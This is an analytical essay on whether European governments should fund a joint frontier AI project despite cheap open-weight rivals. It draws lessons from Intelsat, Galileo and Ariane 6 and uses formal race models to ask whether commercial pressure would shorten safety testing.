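*Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports adoption for another reason. It argues that any lead at the frontier is temporary because rivals free-ride on it, as DeepSeek reportedly did by distilling OpenAI's models. It also questions whether a European supplier is any safer, since companies from anywhere follow rules when breaking them is too expensive. It recommends limiting public investment in computing to what the economy needs to keep going during a disruption.

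By May 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo had changed part of their advice. Adoption is worthwhile only if suppliers keep competing, so they now want middle powers to fund that shared open model, one or two tiers behind the frontier, in case suppliers ration access or one of them locks customers in. A reader of their Silicon Continent essay asked why Europe should spend heavily to join a fight the two expected to be unprofitable. They replied that they wanted only to stay several tiers behind and keep some choice, not to join the fight. Another reader warned that a government-funded competitor could hurt Mistral, which relies partly on customers that regulation requires to buy European.

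The reader who identified as a CERN for AI co-author, and who no longer supports a public rival to the leading companies, said Chinese developers seemed to be reporting inflated results, which was another reason not to rely on open models. The comment is unsigned and gives little detail, but the longer lags on private benchmarks support part of it. The reader advised building more computing capacity in any case, which would be useful for either training a model or running someone else's.

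The think tank behind the plan also sees a role for open models. In its submission on open digital ecosystems, it warns that uncritical use of Chinese models would replace one dependency with another. It proposes steering some of the EU's €2 trillion of annual public purchasing towards European open-weight developers, alongside longer-term investment to reach the frontier. But it wouldn't force public bodies to use open models where closed ones are materially better, and it expects closed models to remain better for many uses. It also reports that Mistral's models trail by 6–12 months and cost more per token.

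*Nineteen thoughts* argues that Europe should become a major customer of American AI companies, which would then lobby against restrictions as Nvidia lobbies to sell chips to China. It rejects both a European state model and the idea that weaker models can replace the best. It notes that Meta will spend $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany's $114 billion defence budget, and was still failing to catch up in June. Meta has since reached the frontier. Quaero, a Franco-German attempt at a European search engine, began in 2005 and had ended by 2013. A reader who supports digital sovereignty objected that the movement doesn't expect to replace American technology, but wants European-owned models, even if they are a few steps behind, so that foreign owners can't extract all the profit.

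Most of these writers agree that Europe shouldn't try to beat the American companies directly. They disagree mainly about how dependable foreign models will be.

### When foreign supply looks unreliable

Two events in 2026 made that question urgent. The first was the American order that took Fable 5 offline in June. The order barred access only for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that to comply, the company had to disable Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for every customer. MLex reported in *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that when the order ended, Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to American organisations but still had to work with the government on wider access for foreign partners.

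The second was China's October proposal to license exports of model weights. ChinaTalk observes that China's list of controlled technologies has mostly covered areas where the country's dominance gives it leverage, such as rare earth processing. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models for now but is making clear that it can.

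European leaders drew on both events. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen at first responded to the American order by calling for the US and the EU to be "strong partners in AI" (The Sun Daily, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, 2026). In August, French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot warned of a "kill switch" in the hands of whoever controls the most powerful models (The National, *'Don't be a spectator'*, 2026).

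On 30 November von der Leyen cited the June order and the Chinese proposal together (TRT Haber, *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*). She said that if Europe relied on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others" (quoted in Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). In early December she told a Paris conference that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependency was riskiest (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

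These events don't strengthen the case for a joint project equally. The American order made closed American models look risky, but that is also a reason to download Chinese weights. Only the Chinese proposal threatens the supply of free models, and even that would grant open-source releases automatic licences and exempt technology that is already public, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). *Nineteen thoughts* suggests that Washington used export controls because they were the easiest way to shut down Fable 5 for everyone, Americans included. If so, the order is weaker evidence that Washington would cut off allies.

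A stricter rule would hurt gradually, as the models people already downloaded became outdated. By Mozilla's figures, if nobody released a better open model for a year, open models' lag behind frontier models would grow from 4.4 to 16.4 months. Frontier models could then handle tasks nearly eight times as long as open models could, compared with 1.7 times now.

A joint project would take years to build, so it couldn't help with a sudden cut-off unless governments had paid for it beforehand, like insurance. Forethought's project would make deployment a major decision, so on paper Washington couldn't withdraw a model from its partners without the agreement of five other founders. But the project would probably hire American companies, and half its data centres would be on American soil. The June order shows how quickly such a company has to obey its own government. Forethought would give every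 founder's leaders access to kill switches in the data centres, which might deter the United States from taking over but wouldn't restore anyone's access to a model.

### Where the money has gone

If worry about foreign supply had become the stronger force, one might expect governments to put new money into a shared frontier model. So far they have mostly funded computing capacity and the use of AI. In July 2026, a month after the American order, the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI data centres, or "gigafactories", with €10 billion of public funding. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) had already described this plan in April, so the order didn't cause it. Von der Leyen's case for independence also predates the order. When the Commission announced its technology sovereignty package in early June, days before Anthropic switched off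 Fable 5, she said Europe couldn't risk depending on others for essential technologies.

The size of an announcement is also a poor measure of support. Warso found that the Commission often builds its headline figures from money it has already committed. In April 2026 the Commission celebrated €1 billion in funding calls for AI adoption, the same amount it had aimed in 2018 to invest in AI every year.

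The gigafactories could train a European model or run Chinese ones, so they suit either side of the debate. The Commission has supported both sides since at least October 2025, when its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, announced competitions to develop frontier models alongside a "buy European AI" approach built on open-source tools (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*).

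The newest European plan leans towards adoption. On the day von der Leyen warned against depending on others, she received a blueprint for industrial AI with ten proposals, which the Commission had brought forward from March 2027. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) lists the blueprint's priorities as healthcare, transport, food and farming, defence and space, manufacturing, and robotics. Asked whether this meant giving up on general-purpose models, von der Leyen said the Commission had begun with the sectors that would benefit most and could add others. She also said Europe needed to move faster on frontier models, but that its chance to lead the world lay in industrial AI.

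In Paris, 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth over €3 billion in total. Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML agreed to develop computing capacity for advanced models. These are mainly company commitments, and they don't show that governments would share the cost of a frontier laboratory.

Japan's support for a model based on DeepSeek is clearer evidence that governments will pay to adapt a free model instead of building one from scratch. But it is one decision, and Japan may still want a joint project for other reasons. Governments have also paid for independence from free foreign services, as Europe did with its satellite navigation system, Galileo.

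None of these decisions separates the effect of free models from that of unreliable supply. Governments were already planning to spend on AI, and most of the money would be useful whether or not they built a frontier model together. EU leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The Commission estimates that technological sovereignty needs at least €500 billion of investment in areas from energy and chips to AI applications, but has not yet proposed how to finance it. Von der Leyen expects the private sector to provide most of the money.

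## What happened to earlier joint projects that met a cheaper rival?

Three joint space projects had to compete with something cheaper: Galileo, Intelsat (the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its proposal) and Ariane 6 (the European rocket that competes with SpaceX). All three survived, though not as their founders planned. Member governments turned Intelsat into a private company, took over the whole cost of building Galileo, and agreed to subsidise Ariane 6.

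All three projects met a rival, so they can show how governments reacted but not how often joint projects survive a rival. They are also large and well documented, and a project that its members quietly dropped when a cheaper rival appeared would be harder to find.

| | Intelsat | Galileo | Ariane 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Members' telephone companies, roughly in proportion to use | EU and European Space Agency; companies were to pay two thirds of deployment | European Space Agency members |
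| Cheaper rival | Domestic and regional satellites, then fibre-optic cable | GPS, free to users | SpaceX |
| Effect on income | Lower prices, but returns near 20% in the early 1990s | Too uncertain for companies to invest without guarantees | Sales not expected to cover costs |
| What members did | Privatised it in 2001 | Agreed in 2007 to pay the full €5.6 billion construction cost | Agreed in 2023 to pay up to €340 million a year |
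| Resulting role | Commercial satellite operator | Public service | Subsidised launcher that keeps Europe's own access to space |

### Intelsat: profitable, but no longer needed

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought, the US government wanted a quick success in the space race, wanted influence in developing countries, and wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from owning the system. Members invested capital, paid for the satellite capacity they used and received a return on their investment.

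Most Intelsat members took part through their national telephone company, which was usually a state monopoly. The White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services*, an economic paper with data up to 1994, cites an estimate that in 86% of countries the same body represented the country in Intelsat and controlled access to the local telephone network. Intelsat's owners were therefore also its main customers, and a rival wanting to carry calls needed their permission. No buyer in the four AI designs would be tied to the project that closely.

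Intelsat also had legal protection at first. The 1964 agreements ruled out separate regional systems, but the permanent agreements of 1973 included a procedure for approving some. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s and from regional ones in the 1980s. Some of its own members built rivals such as Europe's Eutelsat. Forethought's AGI project would likewise begin with restrictions on outside developers, which would last only as long as its members wanted them.

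Fibre-optic cable did more damage to the satellite business. By the mid-1990s it was cheaper than satellites on the busiest routes, and it was better for telephone calls because it avoided the echo caused by the signal's long trip to orbit and back. Satellites were still used for places that cables didn't reach and for broadcasting, where one signal serves many receivers.

Competition then lowered prices even where Intelsat had no rival. Its rules barred it from charging different prices in different countries, so its price cuts in rich countries also applied in poor ones, as Forethought explains. Suppose a project sells €4 billion of services a year to customers with a cheaper alternative and €6 billion to customers without one. If it halves its price for the first group only, it loses €2 billion a year. If it must charge everyone the same price, it loses €5 billion. A joint AI project could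 easily end up with such a rule, because few governments would agree to pay more than their neighbours for the same model.

Intelsat still earned good returns. The White House paper puts its cumulative rate of return from 1973 to 1991 at 15.9%. In July 1994 Intelsat set a target of 20%, which recent returns had nearly reached. Many of the telephone companies earned a second profit by reselling its capacity. These figures predate the full effect of fibre, but they show that Intelsat was not in financial trouble when it began studying changes to its structure in 1993.

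By then the United States, Intelsat's most powerful member, no longer saw much reason to own it. In 1984 the US government decided that more competition in satellite services was in the national interest. New satellite companies then complained that Intelsat's treaty status, and its ownership by foreign telephone companies, kept them from competing effectively, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. Intelsat paid no tax and was immune from competition law. The end of the Cold War also made influence through satellites less important to Washington.

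The White House paper argued on economic grounds that a government body makes sense if a single provider is cheapest, or if the service benefits people who don't pay for it. Fibre and private satellites had weakened both reasons for having Intelsat, so the paper suggested that Intelsat might need to shrink. Intelsat instead wanted to expand into business networks and television broadcasts to homes, a response the paper summed up as "we therefore must find something else to do". If a new venture failed, telephone customers with no alternative might have to pay for it. IBM, the insurer Aetna and Comsat, which managed Intelsat in its early years, formed a satellite venture in 1975 that lost more than $500 million between 1979 and 1984.

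The paper assumed that private companies should provide services wherever possible, which made its conclusion likely. Congress nevertheless ordered privatisation in 2000, and Katkin, a legal scholar, attributes that decision to the spread of private satellites and undersea cables. According to a U.S. Senate report on an earlier version of the law, Intelsat's incentive was that it would get direct access to the American market only once it was private. Intelsat's managers also thought that a private company could make decisions faster. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat moved its business into a holding company in Bermuda, ending 37 years as a treaty organisation, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Privatisation was largely complete by April 2005.

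Supporters of a large public Intelsat argued that its profits could pay for services to poor countries. The White House paper replied that if the new markets were truly competitive, they would leave no surplus to spend. The same objection applies to Forethought's proposal to reserve a tenth of the project's equity for all countries in good standing. If free models remove the project's profits, that share will pay those countries almost nothing.

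Intelsat remained a large company after privatisation. In 2000 it was one of four operators that together took 54% of the industry's $7.2 billion revenue, according to Via Satellite (2002). It later moved into broadband and mobile services. AFCEA, an American defence-communications association, described it as a major supplier to the US government, which had given up its role in governing Intelsat.

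### Galileo: how much did free GPS matter?

GPS existed before Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The US Department of Defense runs GPS and lets anyone use its civil signal for free. European governments still wanted their own system for independence, the expected economic benefits and the technology.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, gives the main account of what went wrong with Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, in *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). In November 2000 the European Commission estimated the total cost at €3.3 billion and said Galileo would need no further subsidy from 2007. In March 2002 governments agreed that companies should pay at least two thirds of the cost of deployment, the stage that would put most of the 30 satellites into orbit. In return the companies would receive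 a concession, a contract to run the system and recover their money from users.

It was unclear which users would pay. Galileo's basic signal would be free, like GPS's. The companies could hope to earn money from more accurate encrypted signals, a guaranteed service for aircraft and ships, and a secure service for governments. The substitute's price *p* was zero, so the price ceiling *p* + *v* was just *v*, the value of whatever Galileo did better.

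Companies were still interested, and four groups had submitted valid bids by December 2003, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2007). Three went through to the next round, one of them withdrew in 2004, and the remaining two merged their bids in 2005. Governments then spent months arguing over which companies would belong to the merged group and where the headquarters and control centres would go. The dispute and its settlement delayed the programme by four and a half months and cost it about €103 million. Negotiations began in January 2006, produced a non-binding outline that November, and stalled early in 2007.

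Free GPS was one reason the public-private partnership for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, failed. The European Court of Auditors lists market risk, the danger that too few customers would pay, as one of three main obstacles, and notes that free GPS signals made revenue hard to predict. The European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007) adds that nobody knew how much governments would use the secure service. It cites a forecast that the wider market for satellite navigation would be worth about €450 billion a year from 2025, but the satellite operator's income was uncertain. The companies wanted the EU to cover the market risk, although the original plan had assumed that they would bear it.

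Europe had already run into the same problem with EGNOS, a smaller system that makes GPS more accurate there. The Commission told the auditors that discussions with the aviation industry had shown how difficult it was to earn money from a signal that anyone could receive for free.

The other two obstacles had nothing to do with GPS. A public agency was designing the system, and the companies didn't want to be responsible if the design was faulty. There was also no legal or insurance model for compensating people harmed by a failure. The Commission mostly blamed the companies, which couldn't agree on a common position. The auditors instead criticised the Commission for never estimating what the system would cost if governments bought it, and for proposing the concession to win political agreement. The auditors had less at stake than the Commission, which was explaining the failure of its own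 plan.

The timing also shows that GPS can't be the whole explanation. European Sources Online's *Galileo public-private partnership crashes to earth* notes that GPS signals were already free in 1999, though less accurate, and companies still bid four years later. Most plausibly, free GPS made the companies demand a guarantee, and disputes and poor preparation stopped the two sides from agreeing on one. Britain's Skynet military satellites, the project that the auditors considered most comparable, had a dependable customer in the Ministry of Defence, a single government sponsor and less technical risk.

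In 2007 governments agreed to pay for all of Galileo and to finish it by 2013. The auditors' figures show what the change cost:

| € billion | 2000 estimate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Development and testing | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| Deployment | 2.15 | 3.40 |
| Total | 3.33 | 5.58 |
| Public share | 1.80 | 5.58 |

The public bill for construction tripled, rising by €3.8 billion. About €1.5 billion of that, or two fifths, replaced the private money in the original plan, and the other €2.3 billion came from higher costs. Governments also faced an estimated €5.3 billion of payments until 2030 to keep the system running.

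The Commission gave several reasons to continue Galileo, none of which required the satellites to make a profit. Border controls, financial transactions and energy networks were coming to rely on satellite navigation, and without Galileo Europe would depend on American, Russian or Chinese systems, all of them military or partly military. European companies hoped to win a third of the €450 billion market. Europe had also already committed €2.5 billion, but this was a weaker reason because spending more wouldn't recover that money.

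In 2004 China joined the body that managed Galileo's development, and an Israeli company joined in 2005. The EU closed that body at the end of 2006 and had trouble transferring their agreements to its successor, which damaged relations with both outside partners.

### Ariane 6: paying to keep a launcher

The European Space Agency (ESA), whose members include many EU governments, paid to develop the Ariane 6 rocket, which ArianeGroup builds. Development cost well over €3.6 billion and each flight costs more than €115 million, according to Atalayar's *Germany's industry gets in return commitment to compete with France's*. Governments and commercial customers can buy launches on Ariane 6, but SpaceX charges less, partly because it lands and reuses the first stages of its rockets. ESA examined the Ariane 6 business plan in 2023 and concluded that it wouldn't work, according to Space Intel Report.

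On 6 November 2023, at a summit in Seville, ESA's members agreed to pay up to €340 million a year towards Ariane 6 flights 16 to 42. They had already made commitments for the first 15 flights, the first of which had recently slipped to 2024 (Reuters, 2023). According to *Space Summit*, published by the French space agency CNES, the new payments were expected to run from 2026 to 2030. If ESA paid the maximum in all five years, it would spend €1.7 billion on 27 flights, or about €63 million each, which is more than half of the estimated cost of a flight. Because the limit is annual, delays would make each flight more expensive. If the 27 flights took seven years and the payments continued at that rate, the subsidy would be about €88 million per flight.

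In return, the companies promised to cut their costs by an average of 11% over those flights. At €115 million a flight, that would save about €12.7 million per flight, or €342 million in total. So members could pay five years of subsidy and get back savings worth roughly one year's subsidy.

France, whose industry leads the project, secured the subsidy to keep Ariane 6 flying and its partners' agreement to help modernise the launch site in French Guiana. In return, Germany negotiated competition among European companies for future rockets, so the maker of Ariane 6 was not promised the next one. Italy got up to €21 million a year for its smaller Vega-C rocket. Foust describes the package in *Europe turns to competition to improve its launch industry's competitiveness* as short-term support for the existing rockets, with much bigger changes later.

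The agreement wasn't binding at first. In July 2025 ESA finished revising its rules for operating the rockets, and that October it signed an agreement on the launch site. According to ESA (2025), on 14 November it signed operating arrangements with Arianespace and ArianeGroup for Ariane 6 and with the Italian company Avio for Vega-C, which put the 2023 decisions into effect. The payments depend on the 16th flight, which CNES expected in 2026 and Space Intel Report expected in 2027.

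### Where the comparison with AI fails

The rivals to these projects arrived slowly or changed little. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, covered every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. But a joint AI project would probably keep its lead for less than a year. Forethought's study of Intelsat focuses on the early years, so it is a better guide to founding a joint project than to running one after rivals appear.

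Governments also had time to react. Intelsat took eight years to get from its first study of restructuring to privatisation, and ESA took two years to turn the Seville deal into signed arrangements. If the price of a given AI ability keeps halving every seven or eight months, as Mozilla's figures suggest, it will fall by a factor of 8 to 11 in two years, and a subsidy negotiated at ESA's pace would be out of date before members signed it.

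The earlier projects also cost governments less. Paying three quarters of the European AI laboratory's budget would cost governments at least 22 times as much each year as the maximum subsidy for Ariane 6. Galileo's entire construction budget, adjusted for inflation, would cover about one year of those payments. European governments have paid for independence before, but not on this scale for a single shared project.

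Copying is much cheaper in AI than in satellites or rockets. A company that wanted to compete with Intelsat had to launch satellites, get permission to operate in each country, and find room in the most useful orbit, where Intelsat had claimed 31 of roughly 180 positions. Even SpaceX can launch only a limited number of rockets a year. A company that hosts an open-weight model faces few such obstacles.

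GPS is the closest parallel to open-weight models because serving one more user costs the provider nothing. But the United States controls every GPS satellite and could withdraw the service, and dependence on a foreign military system was one of the main arguments for finishing Galileo. That argument is weaker against open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw weights that users have already downloaded. But a joint AI project would have one advantage over Galileo, since users must pay to run even a free model.

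A telephone network becomes more useful to each member as others join, which gave governments a reason to belong to Intelsat. A tax office gains almost nothing when another tax office uses the same AI model. Galileo gained from being compatible with its rival, GPS. The EU and the United States agreed in 2004 to make the two systems' open signals work together, and the European Commission expected receivers that used both to do better among tall buildings, where fewer satellites are in view. Galileo is therefore useful even to people who already have GPS. Another general-purpose AI model adds much less for people who already have free ones, unless it is good at something the free ones do badly.

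**Safety.** Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have higher stakes and more important military uses than communications satellites, but doesn't think this undermines the comparison with Intelsat. That view is more convincing for Intelsat's founding than for its privatisation. Private companies were already connecting much of the world, so Intelsat's members could privatise it without abandoning their original aim. Governments that founded an AI project partly for safety could undermine that aim by privatising it.

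Security would also cost more. Galileo's planners left security requirements out of the development budget. In 2004 a security board added requirements that cost an estimated €120 million and led to 1,000 requests for design changes. Those requirements protected a navigation system, whereas a joint AI project would have to prevent the theft of model weights that are worth billions and easy to copy. Its open-weight rivals publish their weights, so they avoid this expense.

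## Would the pressure push the project to race ahead?

A project funded by sales has a reason to release models sooner and spend less time on safety. How strong that reason is depends on whether the followers need to copy the project's models, and on who pays the project's bills during a pause.

### What a month of testing costs

The argument for racing goes as follows:

1. Customers pay a premium only for work that no open-weight model can do.
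2. Open-weight developers keep working whatever the project does, so they decide when the premium ends.
3. If the project spends an extra month testing a finished model, it loses a month in which it could have charged the premium.
4. It still has to pay for its chips and staff during that month.
5. The project can therefore improve its accounts by testing less, releasing sooner and moving chips from safety research to the next model.

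The shorter the project's lead, the more expensive each extra month of testing becomes. If the project just breaks even with one release a year, each month of an eight-month lead earns back an eighth of the year's development cost, and each month of a four-month lead earns back a quarter. At the European laboratory's €10–11.7 billion a year, an extra month of testing would give up about €1.3–1.5 billion with the longer lead and €2.5–2.9 billion with the shorter one.

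Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers react to better models within months. Zvi Mowshowitz links the company's slower growth to people disliking several Opus models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected Opus 5.5 to restore growth, though he also mentions claims that demand is weaker in the third quarter anyway. The rival was another closed model, so a joint project would face some of this pressure even if nobody published any weights.

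Step 5 is the weakest because it treats testing only as a delay. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers as possible consequences of a serious failure at an AI company. A supplier to hospitals and ministries has more trust to lose than most. But the benefit of safety work is hard to see in a company's accounts. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending are unclear, although it also said it believed the market would reward safe systems.

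### Why close competition can speed companies up

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation rose as competition went from weak to moderate, then fell as competition became intense. They studied 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents (weighted by how often later patents cited them) and competition by how thin profit margins were in each of 17 industries. The pattern held when they used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate the effect of competition.

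Their model has two companies selling the same product. Either the two are level or one is a single step ahead. Competition reduces what level companies earn, so getting ahead becomes more valuable and they try harder. This is the *escape-competition* effect. For a company that is behind, competition reduces the reward for drawing level, so it tries less hard. The research effort of each is

*n*(level) = √(*h*² + 2*kπ*) − *h*

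*n*(behind) = √(*h*² + *n*(level)² + 2*π*) − *h* − *n*(level)

where *π* is the leader's profit, *h* is the rate at which a company that is behind catches up by copying without spending anything, and *k* measures competition. It runs from 0.5, when level companies collude fully, to 1, when competition leaves them no profit. The table sets *π* at 0.5.

| Research effort | Level, weakest competition | Level, fiercest competition | Behind, weakest competition | Behind, fiercest competition |
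|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free copying (*h* = 0) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Easy copying (*h* = 0.5) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A free model of equal ability creates nearly the most intense competition possible, since it leaves a competitor with an equally good model almost no profit margin. A joint project level with its rivals would therefore try harder to get ahead, while the European laboratory, starting well behind, would have less commercial reason to try. Copying reduces effort in every column, because a lead is worth less when others can copy it.

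The model also assumes that a company can never get more than one step ahead, because its rival automatically copies the previous step. The leader in the model therefore does no research, whereas Anthropic spends about two thirds of its computing on development. The study measured patents in British industry, where moving fast put nobody else at risk, so it can't show what a project would sacrifice for speed.

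### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that can sacrifice safety to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 is content for another team to succeed safely, while a team with enmity 1 thinks that outcome is as bad as a disaster.

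If every team knows the others' capability, the leader's safety is

*s* = Δ / *e*

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team and *e* is enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses safety of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which gives it at best a 20% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a safe AI, which is worth half as much to it as its own success. The two options are equally good, so it has no reason to cut corners. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay in front. Halving the lead halves the safety.

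This is the clearest formal reason to worry about close followers, but the model assumes a single finish line and a single winner. That fits a race to build AGI better than it fits a market in which each new AI model earns a premium for some months before the next one comes out. The model also counts only the winner's safety, though a careless follower can do harm too.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects as one way to make the race safer. In their model, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/*n* if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity is 1, and capability varies over the same range as safety. Five teams would choose 0.2, and merging them into two would raise that to 0.5. Adding a sixth team to compete with the five would instead lower safety from 0.2 to 0.17. The European laboratory and the Public AI Company would be additional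 competitors, while Forethought and Brundage want to combine existing efforts.

Sharing the winnings reduces enmity, because a rival that owned part of the project would lose less if the project won. In the formula, halving enmity (*e*) doubles the leader's safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) discusses a clause for sharing profits and applies the same model to companies. Forethought's design does something similar by letting very large companies buy shares in the project.

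A project that starts behind may be the most tempted to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development and responded to their opponent's last move. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Aghion and colleagues predict that laggards spend less on research. Both could be true of the European laboratory, which might invest less and also take more risks with what it built. But an idealised game is weak evidence about a laboratory run by governments.

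### Do free models make winning more or less valuable?

Free AI models shrink the prize for being first, which ought to reduce the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to test this with a model of a race between three companies. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each has some ordinary business and one also wins a prize, with better odds for companies that arrive earlier.

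A company will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the industry's total danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning (0.075) and *π* is now the prize as a share of the industry's whole value (half). That comes to 8.3% a month. A common rule that bound all three companies would require only 0.25%, because some company wins the prize however fast they all go.

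In Gan's scenario, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under a common rule. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the 75% comes from another group's worked example, so the direction of the effects is more useful. If an early arrival mattered half as much, racing would take 29 months and the risk would fall to 49%. Halving *π* would have the same effect, because *κ* and *π* affect the results only through their product.

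Free models can raise or lower *π*. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth three times each company's ordinary business. If free models halved only the prize, the hurdle for slowing down would fall from 8.3% to 5.8%. If they halved only ordinary business, it would rise to 10.8%, and if they halved both, it wouldn't change.

The routing data point towards the second case. Customers move easy work to cheap models first and keep paying for the best model on hard tasks, so the ordinary business shrinks faster than the premium. Free models would then intensify the race while reducing everyone's income. This inference rests on a few months of data from customers who switch models unusually readily, and the effect could reverse if customers start using the best open models for hard tasks too.

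### What a pause loses and what speed gains

Suppose the project leads open models by four months. By the lag formula, with Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, its models handle tasks 1.66 times as long as open models can. If the project stops for four months and the followers don't slow down, the ratio falls to 1 and the lead is gone. If it stops for longer, it falls behind.

Restarting after a pause doesn't restore the lead by itself. If the project then advanced 25% faster than its followers, it would gain a quarter of a month on them each month and need 16 months to recover the four months it had lost. Private tests show longer lags of eight to ten months, and with those the same pause would leave a lead of four to six months.

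Racing ahead would gain the project less than it seems to. If open models lag the frontier by 4.4 months, cutting the frontier's doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months raises the project's advantage in task length from 1.74 to 2.14 times. But the lag would still be 4.4 months, so the project would have no more time to sell each model before open models caught up. Open models would also reach each level sooner. Starting from a 12-hour task length, the frontier would reach 48 hours after 8 months instead of 11, and open models would get there after 12.4 months instead of 15.4. Governments would have three months less to prepare for a freely available model of that ability, and the project's safety team would have 4 months for each doubling instead of 5.5.

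That calculation assumes that the followers speed up as much as the leader. If they kept to the old pace, the lag would grow from 4.4 to about 6.5 months within a year, and racing would have given the project a lasting advantage.

Forethought wants the project to pay for much larger training runs so that it can slow down later. If training costs keep growing 2.4 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run three times larger than its competitors' would be about 15 months ahead in spending, and one ten times larger about 32 months ahead. The lead in ability would probably be shorter, since followers find cheaper ways to reach the same result. Forethought accepts that this would make AGI arrive earlier, and thinks that is well worth it for more control over development, including the ability to stop and start. The plan works only if the project uses its lead to proceed cautiously, and investors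 who paid for the larger runs might prefer to use it to increase sales.

### How much do the followers copy?

A pause costs the project less if open-weight developers depend on its models. Developers who train on the answers of a leading model can't start until that model is released, so holding a finished model back for testing delays their copies too. If the project pauses training instead, developers who rely entirely on copying catch up with its last release and then have nothing left to copy. The project loses premium sales for a while, but its next model starts with a full lead over them.

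As a rough rule, a pause makes the next model's lead shorter than the old one by the length of the pause multiplied by the share of the followers' progress that doesn't depend on the leader. The table shows the next model's lead after a four-month pause.

| Share of followers' progress that depends on the leader | Old lead of four months | Old lead of eight months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 4 months |
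| Half | 2 months | 6 months |
| All | 4 months | 8 months |

If followers depend on copying the project, it also gains less by racing, because they speed up whenever it does. The project gains most from racing when its followers are independent, which is also when it loses most by pausing.

There is evidence that open-weight developers copy the leaders and that they do original research. Distillation works, and trailing companies buy practice environments that the leaders paid for first. Tunguz (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which closed models pull ahead, open ones copy them, and the whole market moves faster. But he also notes that Moonshot released a new attention architecture (the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others), so at least one open-weight developer is doing original research. A steady lag of a few months doesn't prove copying, because developers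 who use similar chips and read the same published papers might stay that far behind on their own. Something near the middle row seems more likely than either extreme, but that is a guess.

The table leaves out closed competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't wait for a joint project's releases, so if the project paused alone, it could keep its lead over open models and still lose its best customers. Only a monopoly like the one in Forethought's plan removes that problem. Without one, the project could protect its best model from copying by keeping it off its API, but it would lose the sales it was trying to protect.

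### What the companies did in 2026

Companies may slow down even when doing so means giving up a lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the better model gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, always racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader goes a certain distance past the safe level, then stops until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be stable.

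The companies hold back because a disaster would cost them their future profits. Free models shrink those profits, so a joint project whose product had become a commodity would have less commercial reason to be careful. It might have better, noncommercial reasons, because governments are supposed to count the harm to society, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also counted it would find it easier to slow down.

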